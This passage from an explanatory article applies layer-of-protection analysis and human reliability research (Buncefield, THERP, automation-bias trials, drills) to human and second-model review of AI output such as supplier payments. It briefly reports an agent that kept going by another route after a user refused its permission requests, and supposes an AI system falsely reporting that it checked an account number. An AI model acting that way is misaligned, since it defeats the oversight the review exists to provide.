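The layer stops 72 per cent of harmful outputs, so its PFD is 0.28. That reduces the harm by a factor of about 3.6, which is too little for a tenfold credit. Of the 50 wrong supplier payments a year in the earlier example, the software would flag 40 and the clerk would reject 36. The other 14 would go out, including ten that the clerk never saw.

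Even a reviewer who rejected every flagged harmful output would leave the PFD at 0.2. A PFD of 0.1 requires the software to flag at least 90 per cent of harmful outputs, and if it flags 95 per cent, the reviewer has to reject nearly 95 per cent of those. This assumes that the software doesn't tend to miss the same errors as the reviewer or the AI system, which is doubtful if the flags come from the same model as the outputs or a related one.

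Making the software more sensitive can catch more errors, but it will also flag more correct payments. Suppose it wrongly flags 2 per cent of the 49,950 correct payments. The clerk would receive 999 false flags and 40 true ones, so 96 per cent of the flags would be false. Plant operators reportedly stop relying on alarms when a quarter of them are false. To keep false flags to that share, the software could wrongly flag only about one correct payment in 3,800.

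The reviewer would probably reject fewer than 90 per cent of flagged errors if false flags increased greatly. If a more sensitive setting flagged 95 per cent of errors but the reviewer rejected only 70 per cent of those, the layer would stop 66.5 per cent of errors, fewer than before. A company therefore has to measure the flag and the reviewer together, at the setting it will use.

### Errors that look like correct work

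When a person must approve every output, there is usually no alarm to mark the wrong ones. A payments clerk sees a wrong payment in the same layout as a correct one, and a language model can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. In signal detection terms, the reviewer's sensitivity (d′) may be close to zero unless they look for further evidence.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed AI agent systems in 26 fields. Of these systems, 74 per cent relied primarily on human evaluation, and about 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

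*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied how well people oversee an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps. Some of the agent's work had silent defects, which caused no visible failure. Participants often missed them and still expressed high confidence, and seeing the outcome of the previous round did not correct that confidence. Those who found a defect tended to spend longer on the task and to pause more without typing.

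A visible failure acted somewhat like an alarm. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the defective task came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The paper calls this evidence suggestive, and the numbers are small. Two more successes in the second group would have raised its rate from 9 to 27 per cent. Even the better result corresponds to a PFD of 0.5, although participants had just been warned that the agent could fail.

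*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 36 participants overseeing a coding agent. It attributes the misses to participants running generic checks instead of producing evidence that could reveal the particular defect. For example, a programmer might rerun the existing tests, which all pass, without writing one for the behaviour that the agent has just changed. Similarly, a clerk might check only that every field on a payment form is filled in.

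These findings concern short tasks with a coding agent, so they don't provide a PFD for a clerk or an editor. They do show that a reviewer's confidence in the output, a common form of evidence, is a poor guide to whether the output was sound.

### Errors that are rare

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) tested this by having people label images and varying the share that contained the target. As that share fell, people missed more targets and raised fewer false alarms. In one of its studies, individuals missed more than half of the targets when 10 per cent of the images contained one.

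Wrong payments in our example are a hundred times rarer than that, at one in 1,000. The experiment did not involve checking AI output, and its figures should not be extended that far. The direction of the effect is still a problem for companies that test reviewers on samples full of errors, because the reviewers will probably catch a smaller share in ordinary work. Improving the AI system can also make the review worse, because a clerk with a tenth as many errors to find may miss a larger share of them.

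Combining several people's labels generally reduced mistakes, but it did not reduce misses at 10 per cent prevalence. This is because if each of three people independently misses 55 per cent of targets, a majority vote misses about 57 per cent. Letting any one of them reject an output would reduce the misses to 0.55³, or about 17 per cent, but would cause more false rejections. A company that adds reviewers therefore has to decide how to combine their answers.

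### Confidence scores, highlighting and explanations

Developers can try to supply the missing signal by displaying the model's confidence, highlighting doubtful passages or explaining the output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* says that explanations and information about uncertainty may be necessary for effective oversight, and that success depends partly on how easy the errors are to detect. This is a proposal about what reviewers need and does not show that they catch more errors when they have it.

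A confidence score helps a reviewer find errors if they tend to have low scores, and it can do harm if they don't. If 30 of the 50 wrong payments have high scores and the clerk closely reads only low-scoring payments, the clerk can find at most 20 of the errors, or 40 per cent. Highlighting carries a similar risk because a reviewer may pay less attention to whatever is not highlighted, and an explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive.

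Two systems that are almost equally accurate can also need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites READY, a project that measures how much oversight systems need. READY compared two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For both to reach 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of the first system's work and 29.6 per cent of the second's. At 50,000 payments a year, the first system would need 4,800 more reviews. One possible reason is that the second system's errors were easier to pick out in advance.

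The content of an agent's request for permission also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that uninformative approval requests, which showed the command but not its effect, contributed to 31 of them. A request to run a setup script looks routine, yet approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Stating the effect, such as the number of files the command would delete, would give the user something to judge.

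*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) similarly distinguishes technical users, who can judge the raw text of a command, from other people, who typically cannot. Some products therefore explain why an action is risky. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse. This would give permission requests priorities similar to those of plant alarms.

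### How often people approve

An alarm should sound only for an abnormal condition, but many agents also ask permission for ordinary actions, so the user has to work out which request is abnormal. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports that some users turn the requests off because they would otherwise face hundreds in a session. Automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of the 290 reports the paper collected. Because these were all reports of problems, that share does not show how often automatic approval leads to one.

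Suppose an agent makes 200 permission requests in a four-hour session. That is about eight every ten minutes, four times the alarm rate considered the most a plant operator can manage over a long period. The comparison is rough, because a permission request may need less thought than an alarm. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security*, Anthropic reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, makes 84 per cent fewer requests when it can act freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. At that rate, the 200 requests would fall to 32, or about 1.3 every ten minutes. The protection then depends on whether someone has set the sandbox's limits correctly.

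Reviewers can also approve more often with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) compared the earlier and later reviews of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, with a median of 17 reviews each. Approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent of reviews, while requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent.

The figures could mean that reviewers became less careful, as the title suggests, or that the code improved. If 15 per cent of the early changes needed correction and every request for changes was justified, reviewers at first caught about 75 per cent of the faulty changes. Later they caught only 37 per cent if the share needing correction was still 15 per cent, but still 75 per cent if that share had halved to 7.5 per cent. The study looked for the shift in each agent separately, on the reasoning that an improvement in one agent's code would make its shift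 stand out. That check cannot rule out that all the agents improved at once, or that reviewers learned to request changes only where they mattered.

*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust. Yet according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced Claude Code users approve automatically more often and also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may have moved from approving each step to watching the work as a whole.

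A high approval rate alone is therefore as ambiguous as a flat merge rate, and does not prove poor review. If 50 of 50,000 payments are wrong, a perfect clerk approves 99.9 per cent. A clerk who rejects 25 wrong payments and 25 correct ones approves the same percentage but misses half the errors.

A refusal does not always stop the action. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent then continued another way. They could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit they had tried to set. The operators at Milford Haven had a comparable problem when their screens showed a shut valve as open.

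## Is the person independent of what went wrong?

An operator with a distinct alarm and half an hour to respond still gives no protection if the alarm relies on the same stuck gauge that started the sequence. LOPA multiplies the frequency of the initiating fault by the probability that the operator's response fails, which is correct only if the fault doesn't change that probability. Analysts therefore check whether anything the response depends on, including the operator, has already failed in the scenario.

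### When the operator made the mistake

Suppose the tank's gauge works, but the operator forgets to stop the transfer and the rising petrol sets off the separate high-level alarm. Bridges and colleagues give no credit for the same operator's response to that alarm, because whatever caused the first error may still be present. The operator may be tired, ill, drunk, distracted, overloaded or new to the job, or may be following a faulty instruction.

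HSE applies the same rule in its simplest form of LOPA, and acknowledges that this gives people no credit for recovering from their own mistakes. To claim some credit, a company needs a human reliability specialist to study the type of error, the warnings available, how well they help the operator recognise the error, and how much time remains to correct it.

Whether the operator is independent of what went wrong can depend on the type of error. An operator who forgot the transfer learns something new from the alarm, but one who overestimated the room left in the tank still believes there is plenty and may think the alarm is false.

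An example hazard-study table from Bridges and colleagues shows how easily an analyst can overlook the rule. The cause is a failure to switch away from a storage sphere before its level gets too low. They reject the ordinary low-level alarm because it is part of the cause. They then list a possible human layer, in which an operator answers an alarm from separate transmitters and has more than 60 minutes to switch. They do not specify in the table who answers. If the operator who failed to switch also answers the alarm, their own rule excludes the response, regardless of the time available.

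One operator cannot count as two layers either. If a high alarm and a high-high alarm have separate sensors but the same person answers both, both layers fail when that person is out of the control room. HSE's laboratory found this mistake in some of the fuel-storage studies it reviewed.

HSE takes a similar view of software that helps the operator. Operators can often set their own reminders that a transfer is nearly finished, and some systems warn of a stuck gauge. These aids depend on the person who is already controlling the transfer, so HSE counts them as part of that person's reliability. It also warns analysts to check whether operators have come to rely on these aids to decide when to act.

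### Sensors, valves and controllers

For complete independence, HSE requires the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the final device to differ from those in the initiating event and in every other credited layer. The same response can therefore earn credit against one cause and none against another:

| What starts the overflow | Response that earns no credit | Response that may earn credit |
|---|---|---|
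| The gauge sticks | Answering an alarm from the same gauge | Answering an alarm with its own sensor |
| The inlet valve fails to close | Operating the same valve again | Closing another valve or stopping the pump |
| The operator forgets to stop the transfer | The same operator answers the alarm | A different person answers the alarm |
| Someone elsewhere sends fuel to the wrong tank | The person who misrouted it notices | The tank's operator answers the alarm |

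An analyst who overlooks this can miss most of the risk. Suppose staff make 100 transfers a year and the operator forgets to stop one in 1,000, which adds 0.1 initiating events a year. The stuck gauge still leads to 0.0001 overflows a year. For the forgotten transfer, the analyst can credit only the automatic shut-off, so the overflow frequency is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year. The total is 0.0011 a year, eleven times the target, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the operator's error.

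Even the credit against the stuck gauge depends on which version of HSE's method the company uses. In the strictest version, if the ordinary control system has a fault, no other part of that system counts as a protection layer, including the operator who runs the transfer. The more detailed version allows that operator up to a tenfold credit for responding to an independent alarm after a gauge failure.

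HSE and PII both allow layers to share a controller, the computer that processes the signals, within limits. Bridges and colleagues allow layers to share the controller's main circuit board, but not sensors or the small pipes (and their valves) that connect instruments to the process. HSE requires separate sensors and final devices because experience shows that these cause most control-system failures. It normally requires separate input and output cards too. It allows credit for at most two functions that run through the ordinary control system, or one if a fault in that system started the sequence. A company needs a detailed analysis to claim two, and HSE notes that some companies never allow more than one through the same controller.

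The allowance does not help if the controller itself failed. A frozen controller may display an old level, sound no alarm and not respond to the operator's command to close the valve.

For the same reasons, HSE refuses to credit the operator's response in the three situations Chambers describes: the operator uses another layer's final device, relies on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm display, or has other demands on their time. If the automatic shut-off fails because its valve is stuck, the operator cannot close that valve from the control room either. A busy transfer can both cause the first error and keep the operator from answering the alarm.

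Competing duties are the hardest of these to find because they don't appear on an equipment diagram. According to Chambers, operators at fuel depots calculate the space in the tank before a delivery, set up the route, check that the right tank is filling, monitor it, switch to the next tank and stop the flow. The same people may also check levels and answer both the ordinary and the critical alarms.

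### Buncefield, 2005

At the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, the operator's display and three of the alarms depended on one gauge. HSE and the Environment Agency, which together form the Competent Authority for major accident hazards in England and Wales, investigated the accident there. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011) gives the times:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18:50 on 10 December 2005 | Petrol starts to flow from a pipeline into Tank 912, which can hold six million litres. |
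| 03:05 on 11 December | The gauge sticks. The display shows a constant level while the tank keeps filling. |
| By 05:37 | Petrol spills from vents in the roof. |
| 06:01 | Someone presses the fire alarm, which also starts a water pump. The vapour cloud explodes almost immediately, probably because of a spark from the pump. |

The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died.

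The supervisors had about two and a half hours after the gauge stuck to prevent the overflow. The gauging system had a "user" alarm that they could set, a high alarm and a high-high alarm. All three compared the gauge's reading with a limit. The reading had stopped below every limit, so none of them sounded, and the supervisors were used to waiting for an alarm before acting.

If an analyst had credited a response to each of these three alarms with a PFD of 0.1, the worksheet would have shown a thousandfold reduction in risk. But the three responses together had a PFD of 1 when the gauge was stuck.

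The tank also had a high-level switch, which was meant to shut the incoming pipelines and sound an alarm. It shared no sensor with the gauge, but it did not work. After a test, the switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The installers thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off, and nobody at the site knew what it was for.

The two devices shared a maintenance contractor, although a diagram of sensors and wiring would have shown them as independent. Motherwell Control Systems had installed the switch and looked after the gauge, which had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Neither the contractor nor the site's managers properly investigated why it kept sticking. The Competent Authority points out that the site depended more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because staff often left the switch inoperable.

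Supervisors had no other good source of information about the delivery. They could not see whether the pipeline was running or how fast the petrol was flowing. They could in theory work out the flow from the rise in the tank's level, but the level reading came from the same gauge. Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge.

A separate flow reading would have exposed the fault. At 550 cubic metres an hour, about 1,400 cubic metres, nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity, would have entered between 03:05 and 05:37 while the display showed no rise. Later versions of the gauging system could sound an alarm when the level did not match the filling data.

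A supervisor who suspected a problem would have faced other obstacles. The system had only one screen, and Tank 912's window was at or near the back of a stack of tank displays. A red emergency stop button on the screen was supposed to close the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this. To stop the flow from this pipeline, they would have had to phone another terminal or have someone use a manual call point on the neighbouring site.

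The accident had other causes too. Supervisors worked 12-hour shifts, sometimes 84 hours a week, and there is evidence that they were confused that night about which pipeline was filling which tank. A working gauge might not have prevented every mistake under those conditions, but better-rested supervisors would still have had the same false reading in front of them.

According to Chambers, fuel depots after Buncefield still relied on operators for both control and risk reduction, but added an electromechanical layer as a final protection.

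### How much does partial dependence cost?

LOPA treats a layer as either independent or not. THERP, the method in Swain and Guttmann's nuclear handbook, allows for degrees. It divides the dependence between two human actions into five levels, with an equation for each. If N is the chance that a person fails at the second task under ordinary conditions, the equations give the chance of failing at it once the first action has failed:

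| Dependence | Equation | N = 0.1 | N = 0.05 | N = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 0.145 | 0.098 | 0.060 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All five equations have the same form:

chance of the second failure = k + (1 − k) × N

Here k is the share of cases in which the first failure leads to the second. In the remaining cases, the person fails at the ordinary rate. The value of k is 0 for zero dependence and rises through 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 to 1 for complete dependence.

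An operator who normally fails with a probability of 0.1 is already at LOPA's limit. Even low dependence raises that probability to 0.145, which earns no credit. To stay within the limit under low dependence, the operator's normal probability of failure would have to be about 0.05 or less. Under moderate dependence, no operator could stay within the limit, because the first failure alone causes the second in one case in seven, a probability of about 0.14.

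The equations also suggest that giving no credit is conservative. Even with high dependence, the operator who forgot the transfer would answer the alarm 45 per cent of the time. That cuts the risk by a factor of about 1.8, which is too little to count in LOPA.

Moving from moderate to high dependence more than doubles the failure probability, so the results depend heavily on the level the analyst picks. Swain and Guttmann set the shares by judgement rather than fitting them to failure records.

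In May 2021 the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, published a general method that includes a dependency model for analysing how a first human failure changes the context of later actions. For the tank operator, an analyst would assess how missing the stopping point affected the time remaining and the operator's workload and understanding of the situation, then work out the new error probability from those changes.

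THERP's equations describe successive human actions, so using them for an AI system and its reviewer is only an analogy. An AI system does not get tired as a reviewer does, but the two can still fail together because they rely on the same information or because the reviewer trusts the system. The general form of the equations is still useful if a company can measure k for its own reviewers instead of taking it from the table.

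### Reviewers who share the AI system's mistake

In the supplier-payment example, suppose the finance manager tells the AI system to pay the full amount on each invoice, forgetting that some suppliers have issued credit notes that reduce what the company owes. The system follows the instruction, and the manager approves the payments because each one matches the invoice and the instruction. The same-operator rule applies here too, because the manager reviews the payments using the same mistaken belief that caused the error.

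The manager may still catch other errors well. If the system misreads an account number, the manager did not cause the mistake and can find it by comparing the payment with the invoice. A company therefore has to assess the reviewer separately for each kind of error, as in the table of tank overflows. If it wants credit for review as protection against bad instructions, someone else has to check the payments, working from the supplier's account rather than from the instruction.

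A reviewer who reads only the AI system's summary is in much the same position as the supervisors at Buncefield. Suppose the system misreads an account number and then reports that it has checked the number against the supplier register. The clerk sees the wrong number and a statement that it is right. If the clerk asks the system to confirm the number, the answer comes from the same source and is no more independent than a second alarm on the same gauge.

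The clerk needs evidence that the error has not touched, and which evidence that is depends on the error:

| What the clerk checks | Misread account number | Forged invoice with a new account | Ignored credit note |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system's summary | Not revealed | Not revealed | Not revealed |
| The original invoice | Revealed | Not revealed | Not revealed |
| A supplier register that another team maintains | Revealed | Revealed | Not revealed |
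| A statement of account obtained directly from the supplier | Revealed if it includes bank details | Revealed | Revealed |

The table applies when the clerk opens these documents separately from the AI system. If the system fetches the invoice and shows the clerk the relevant lines, it may fetch the wrong invoice or show the wrong lines. The register is no longer independent if the AI system can edit it, because a payment based on a false entry would then match the register.

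Totals from another source can help, as a flow reading would have at Buncefield. If the purchasing department's records show that the company owes £400,000 this week and the system has prepared payments of £460,000, something is wrong, even if every payment looks right by itself. The total does not show which payment is wrong or reveal a payment of the right amount to the wrong account.

The reviewer also needs an independent way to act. A rejection button that sends a request to the AI system depends on that system to carry out the rejection. If the bank holds the payments and releases only those that the clerk has approved through a separate login, a faulty AI system cannot send the money by ignoring the clerk. The stop button at Buncefield was not connected, which is a reason to test the bank's hold with a harmless payment before claiming credit for it.

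### A second model as the checker

Some companies may use a second AI model to check the first. This can cost far less than a human reviewer, but the two models may make the same mistake if they were trained on much the same text, come from the same developer or were given the same faulty document.

HSE allows two layers to share a controller because experience shows that sensors and valves fail more often than the controller between them. In an AI system, the model may well be the least reliable part, so an analyst has no similar reason to let two layers share it.

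A general accuracy score does not measure this dependence. If the second model catches 90 per cent of the errors that testers have inserted in a set of payments, that suggests a PFD of 0.1. But a confusing invoice layout that leads the first model to make an error may also lead the second model to miss it. If this happens with 30 per cent of the first model's errors, and the second model misses 10 per cent of the rest, its chance of missing an error is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37.

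The company can measure the figure directly by giving the second model real errors from the first. A model from another developer, with its own copy of the source documents, would probably have less in common with the first model, but the company still has to test this. It also can't give the second model and a human reviewer a tenfold credit each if the person mostly reads the second model's verdict, because one error by that model would then defeat both.

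### What wrong advice does to people

A reviewer with independent evidence may still not use it because of automation bias. Researchers usually measure this bias by deliberately giving people wrong advice and comparing their accuracy with that of people who had correct advice or none.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. Each physician diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from a language model. One group received sound recommendations for all six cases, while the other received recommendations into which the researchers had put deliberate errors for three of the six.

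Physicians given sound recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations included errors averaged 73.3 per cent. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Only half of the second group's cases contained an error, so the average probably understates the effect of wrong advice on an individual case. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

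The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot separate the harm of wrong advice from the loss of good advice. An earlier experiment can. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) had 457 American clinicians judge the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases:

| Advice | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 2.9 points higher |
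| Standard model with explanations | 4.4 points higher |
| Deliberately biased model | 11.3 points lower |
| Deliberately biased model with explanations | 9.1 points lower |

The explanations highlighted the parts of a chest X-ray that had influenced the model. They did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased model, even though some of them highlighted areas that were irrelevant to the diagnosis.

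These figures give a rough value for k. Without advice, the clinicians were wrong 27 per cent of the time. With the biased model, they were wrong 38.3 per cent of the time. If all the biased predictions were wrong, then:

k = (0.383 − 0.27) ÷ (1 − 0.27) = 0.15

That is close to THERP's share for moderate dependence. The agreement may be a coincidence, and the figure applies to one task. But if k were 0.15 for a reviewer of AI output, the review could not qualify for a tenfold credit, even if the reviewer never made a mistake without the AI system's influence.

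An older study of breast X-rays, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), found a much larger effect. In it, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious each image was on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system, and some of the suggestions were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 20 per cent of the time, moderately experienced ones 25 per cent and very experienced ones 45 per cent.

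Experience helped, but even the most experienced group failed to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions. This study also had no condition without advice. Some of the images may have been hard to rate anyway, so the suggestions may not explain the whole drop.

The doctors in these experiments were making a diagnosis with AI assistance, while a payments clerk may have nothing to do except find errors. That could make the clerk more suspicious. But all three experiments contained far more wrong advice than the clerk sees. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, the clerk sees the system get hundreds right between errors, and each gives some reason to trust it.

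### Judging first and seeing the AI's answer afterwards

One remedy is to make the reviewer record an answer before seeing the AI system's. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional judgement first were less likely to agree with the AI system.

The radiologists were less likely to agree with the system, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion, and they found its advice less useful. The extra step did not make them slower overall. So the procedure made the radiologists more independent, but in some cases this meant keeping their own wrong answers when the system was right.

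Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. In an experiment with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals, some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. As a group, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions more than adding explanations did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so staff at a company that uses such a design may look for ways around it.

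For payments, the clerk could enter the account number and amount from the original invoice without seeing the AI system's version. Software would then compare the two and hold the payment if they differed. The AI system's answer couldn't influence the clerk, and the comparison wouldn't depend on anyone's attention. This check would still miss a forged invoice or an ignored credit note, since the clerk and the AI system would both work from the same invoice.

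The clerk's own mistakes add to the work. If the clerk makes an entry error in one payment out of 100, the comparison will hold about 500 of the 50,000 payments a year because of the clerk and at most 50 because of the AI system. More than nine out of ten disagreements would then be the clerk's fault. A clerk who learns this may start to settle every disagreement in the AI system's favour, which would bring back the dependence the procedure was meant to remove. To prevent this, someone else could settle the disagreements from the invoice, or the clerk could enter the payment again without seeing either version.

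Separate entry also takes time. At three minutes a payment, the clerk could enter only about half of the year's payments. The company could reserve separate entry for the largest 5 per cent, which would take 125 hours, but it could then claim credit only against errors in those 2,500 payments.

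## Do training and drills show that the response works?

The tank operator may have 30 minutes, a distinct alarm and a valve independent of the stuck gauge, and still close the wrong valve. A training record shows only that the operator once completed a course. To credit the response, the company needs evidence that everyone who may be on duty can carry it out now and will still be able to next year.

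### The guide, the training and the records

PII requires a written troubleshooting guide for each credited alarm, rather than a fixed procedure, because nobody can predict what state the plant will be in when the alarm sounds. Bridges and colleagues want the guide to cover the immediate action, how to decide whether the alarm is real, how to find and fix the cause, and how to fix or bypass the problem.

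For our tank, the guide might tell the operator to stop the transfer, measure the level by hand, check the ordinary gauge, and send deliveries to another tank until technicians finish the repair. Much of the guide comes from the hazard study. If the study lists an open bypass valve as a possible cause, the guide tells the operator to make sure the valve is shut.

Initial training starts with reading the guide and continues in a classroom or on a simulator. According to Bridges, it should cover why the action matters, which judgements the guide leaves to the operator, and what tools the job needs. A written exam is optional.

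Every operator on every shift has to complete the training, including anyone who covers for illness or holidays, because one untrained stand-in can remove the credit. If the regular operators fail 5 per cent of the time and a stand-in who works a tenth of the shifts fails 60 per cent of the time, the average probability of failure is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.105, which is above the 0.1 limit for credit.

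Bridges and Clark (2011) assume in *LOPA and Human Reliability* that a response always fails if the guide leaves out the step, the initial training does not emphasise it, or operators do not practise it often enough. They assume the same if a site relies on drills but has no record of them. These assumptions are too pessimistic as an estimate of what operators would do, but they work as a rule for refusing credit.

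The site also has to keep enough results for each response to support its PFD statistically. An auditor then checks the procedures, the training and the results, typically after the first year and then every five years.

### How American reactor operators requalify

The United States sets stricter rules for the people who operate nuclear reactors in 10 CFR 55.59. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, listed the following requirements in August 2026.

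Each licensed operator's requalification programme lasts at most two years, and the next begins promptly afterwards. Operators must pass a written examination and, every year, an operating test. They must also practise certain events on the plant or a simulator, including a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power once a year, unless the NRC has approved a different programme. Supervisors or trainers observe how they perform. If an operator fails, the NRC may require more training before the operator returns to duty. The plant keeps the test papers and results until the operator's six-year licence comes up for renewal.

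The annual test covers a "comprehensive sample" of the operator's tasks, so the regulation does not require a yearly test of every operator on every alarm. PII's papers sometimes describe the test more broadly.

Bridges and Clark report that one nuclear plant gives each operator about 200 hours of refresher training a year. Operators spend 60 of those hours, about 3 per cent of their working year, showing that they can respond to critical alarms. Operators tested this way reportedly notice, diagnose and correct the problem within ten minutes at least 90 per cent of the time. This claim is based partly on the plant's internal records, which Bridges and Clark do not reproduce.

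The regulations on operators' licences may change. NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) lists a revision, with a proposed rule then expected in April 2026.

### Four ways to support a PFD

PII accepts four kinds of evidence for the PFD of a human response. From weakest to strongest, they are expert judgement, generic industry data, a prediction calculated from working conditions, and results from the site.

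Expert judgement is enough to justify a PFD of 0.1 if the operator has at least 15 minutes, follows explicit instructions, can see whether the action has worked, and does not need help from others. A response that meets these four conditions can be credited without any drills, which is hard to reconcile with PII's complaint about companies that claim 0.1 because they have a procedure and a training programme. Bridges also lets a site return to expert judgement after a year or two of drills.

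PII's own hazard-study example has a similar weakness. It recommends that a guide describe how to respond to a low level and that each operator practise the response once a year, and it states that these steps will make the response a valid layer. Practice gives operators a chance to succeed, but the results are needed to show whether they do.

### PII's formula

For a prediction, PII adapts SPAR-H, a simplified method for estimating human error that the NRC published in 2005. The PFD is a product of three terms:

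PFD = 0.0008 × H × P

- 0.0008 is the lowest error rate in the method, for a task that someone practises several times a day.
- H is the product of the multipliers for conditions such as time, fatigue and the quality of procedures. It is 1 if all of them are good.
- P is the practice factor, (250 ÷ n)^0.6 + 0.4 × (n ÷ 1000)², where n is the number of times a year that the operator practises the response or answers the real alarm.

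A worked example by Bridges confirms that the terms are multiplied: 0.0008 × 6.0 × 16.5 = 0.079. He uses a practice factor of 16.5 for two practices a year, but the printed formula gives 18.1. Using 18.1 would raise the PFD to 0.087, which is still low enough for the credit.

At one practice a year, P is about 27. The table shows the PFD for several sets of conditions:

| Conditions | H | PFD at one practice a year | PFD at four practices a year |
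|---|---|---|---|
| Everything good | 1 | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| Slight fatigue, and no rules for spoken messages | 6 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Incomplete procedure | 8 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Slight fatigue, and procedures at most 75 per cent accurate | 40 | 0.88 | 0.38 |

If operators practise once a year, an incomplete procedure removes the credit. Practising four times a year restores it, or the site could complete the procedure, which would lower the PFD to 0.022 without more practice.

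The last row uses values that PII's 2026 table labels normal for the process industry. With these values, each operator would have to practise each response 38 times a year for the site to earn a tenfold credit. The 2017 table gave the normal multiplier for procedures as 3 instead of 20. With a multiplier of 3, H is 6 and two practices a year are enough. Whether an ordinary plant can use the method therefore depends on which value PII considers normal.

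The formula is proprietary, and Bridges and colleagues do not show how PII calibrated it. They modified the SPAR-H multipliers partly with internal data that the paper does not include, and they give no derivation for the 0.0008 or the power of 0.6. There are also signs that the numbers need care:

- With good conditions and one practice a year, the formula gives 0.022. The same paper puts the best observed performance for answering a critical alarm at about 0.1 or slightly better.
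- With no procedure (times 20) and poor training (times 10), it gives 0.022 × 200 = 4.4, which is impossible for a probability.
- PII's 2011 formula started from 0.01 and used a power of 0.25 for practice. Under that power, going from one practice a year to four reduces errors by 29 per cent, compared with 56 per cent now.

The choice of power can determine whether the response qualifies for credit. If four practices reduced the 0.18 in the third row by only 29 per cent, the PFD would be about 0.12, which is too high.

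A trained specialist needs about 15 minutes to apply the formula to one response. A drill takes about as long, and Bridges and colleagues conclude that drills are probably the better method.

### 98 drills without a failure

The response times given earlier came from drills on 12 alarms at three chemical companies. Supervisors or engineers handed the alarm cards to randomly chosen operators, mostly with little warning. Operators passed a test if they took the right action within the MART, and they passed all 98 tests.

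Staff at first resisted the drills, then came to value them as a reminder of what to do. The drills also showed whether the response was physically possible, such as whether someone had locked the valve or removed the wrench.

Each response had only 5 to 12 tests, though, so the evidence for any single one is weak. If an operator fails one time in ten, the chance of passing 29 tests in a row is 0.9²⁹, or just under 5 per cent. A site therefore needs about 29 tests without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is no higher than 10 per cent. At the same confidence level, the rate could still be as high as 45 per cent after five successes and 22 per cent after twelve.

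Pooling the tests gives a stronger result:

| Company | Tests, all passed | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Same rate, doubled for stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 15% | 31% |
| B | 20 | 14% | 28% |
| C | 60 | 4.9% | 9.7% |
| All three | 98 | 3.0% | 6.0% |

The last column follows advice from Bridges and colleagues to double the error rate from drills, because a real alarm is more stressful than a card in a drill. Doubling an observed rate of zero changes nothing, so the doubling has to apply to the highest error rate consistent with the test results. By that measure, only Company C had enough tests of its own to support a PFD of 0.1. A site that wants to allow for stress needs about 59 tests without a failure to support that PFD.

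Pooling the results is fair only if the responses are equally difficult and the operators equally good. Staff at the three companies thought both were true because the responses looked the same across operators and alarms. But when everyone passes, the results can't test that assumption, because a difficult alarm with five lucky passes has the same record as an easy one.

### How many tests are enough?

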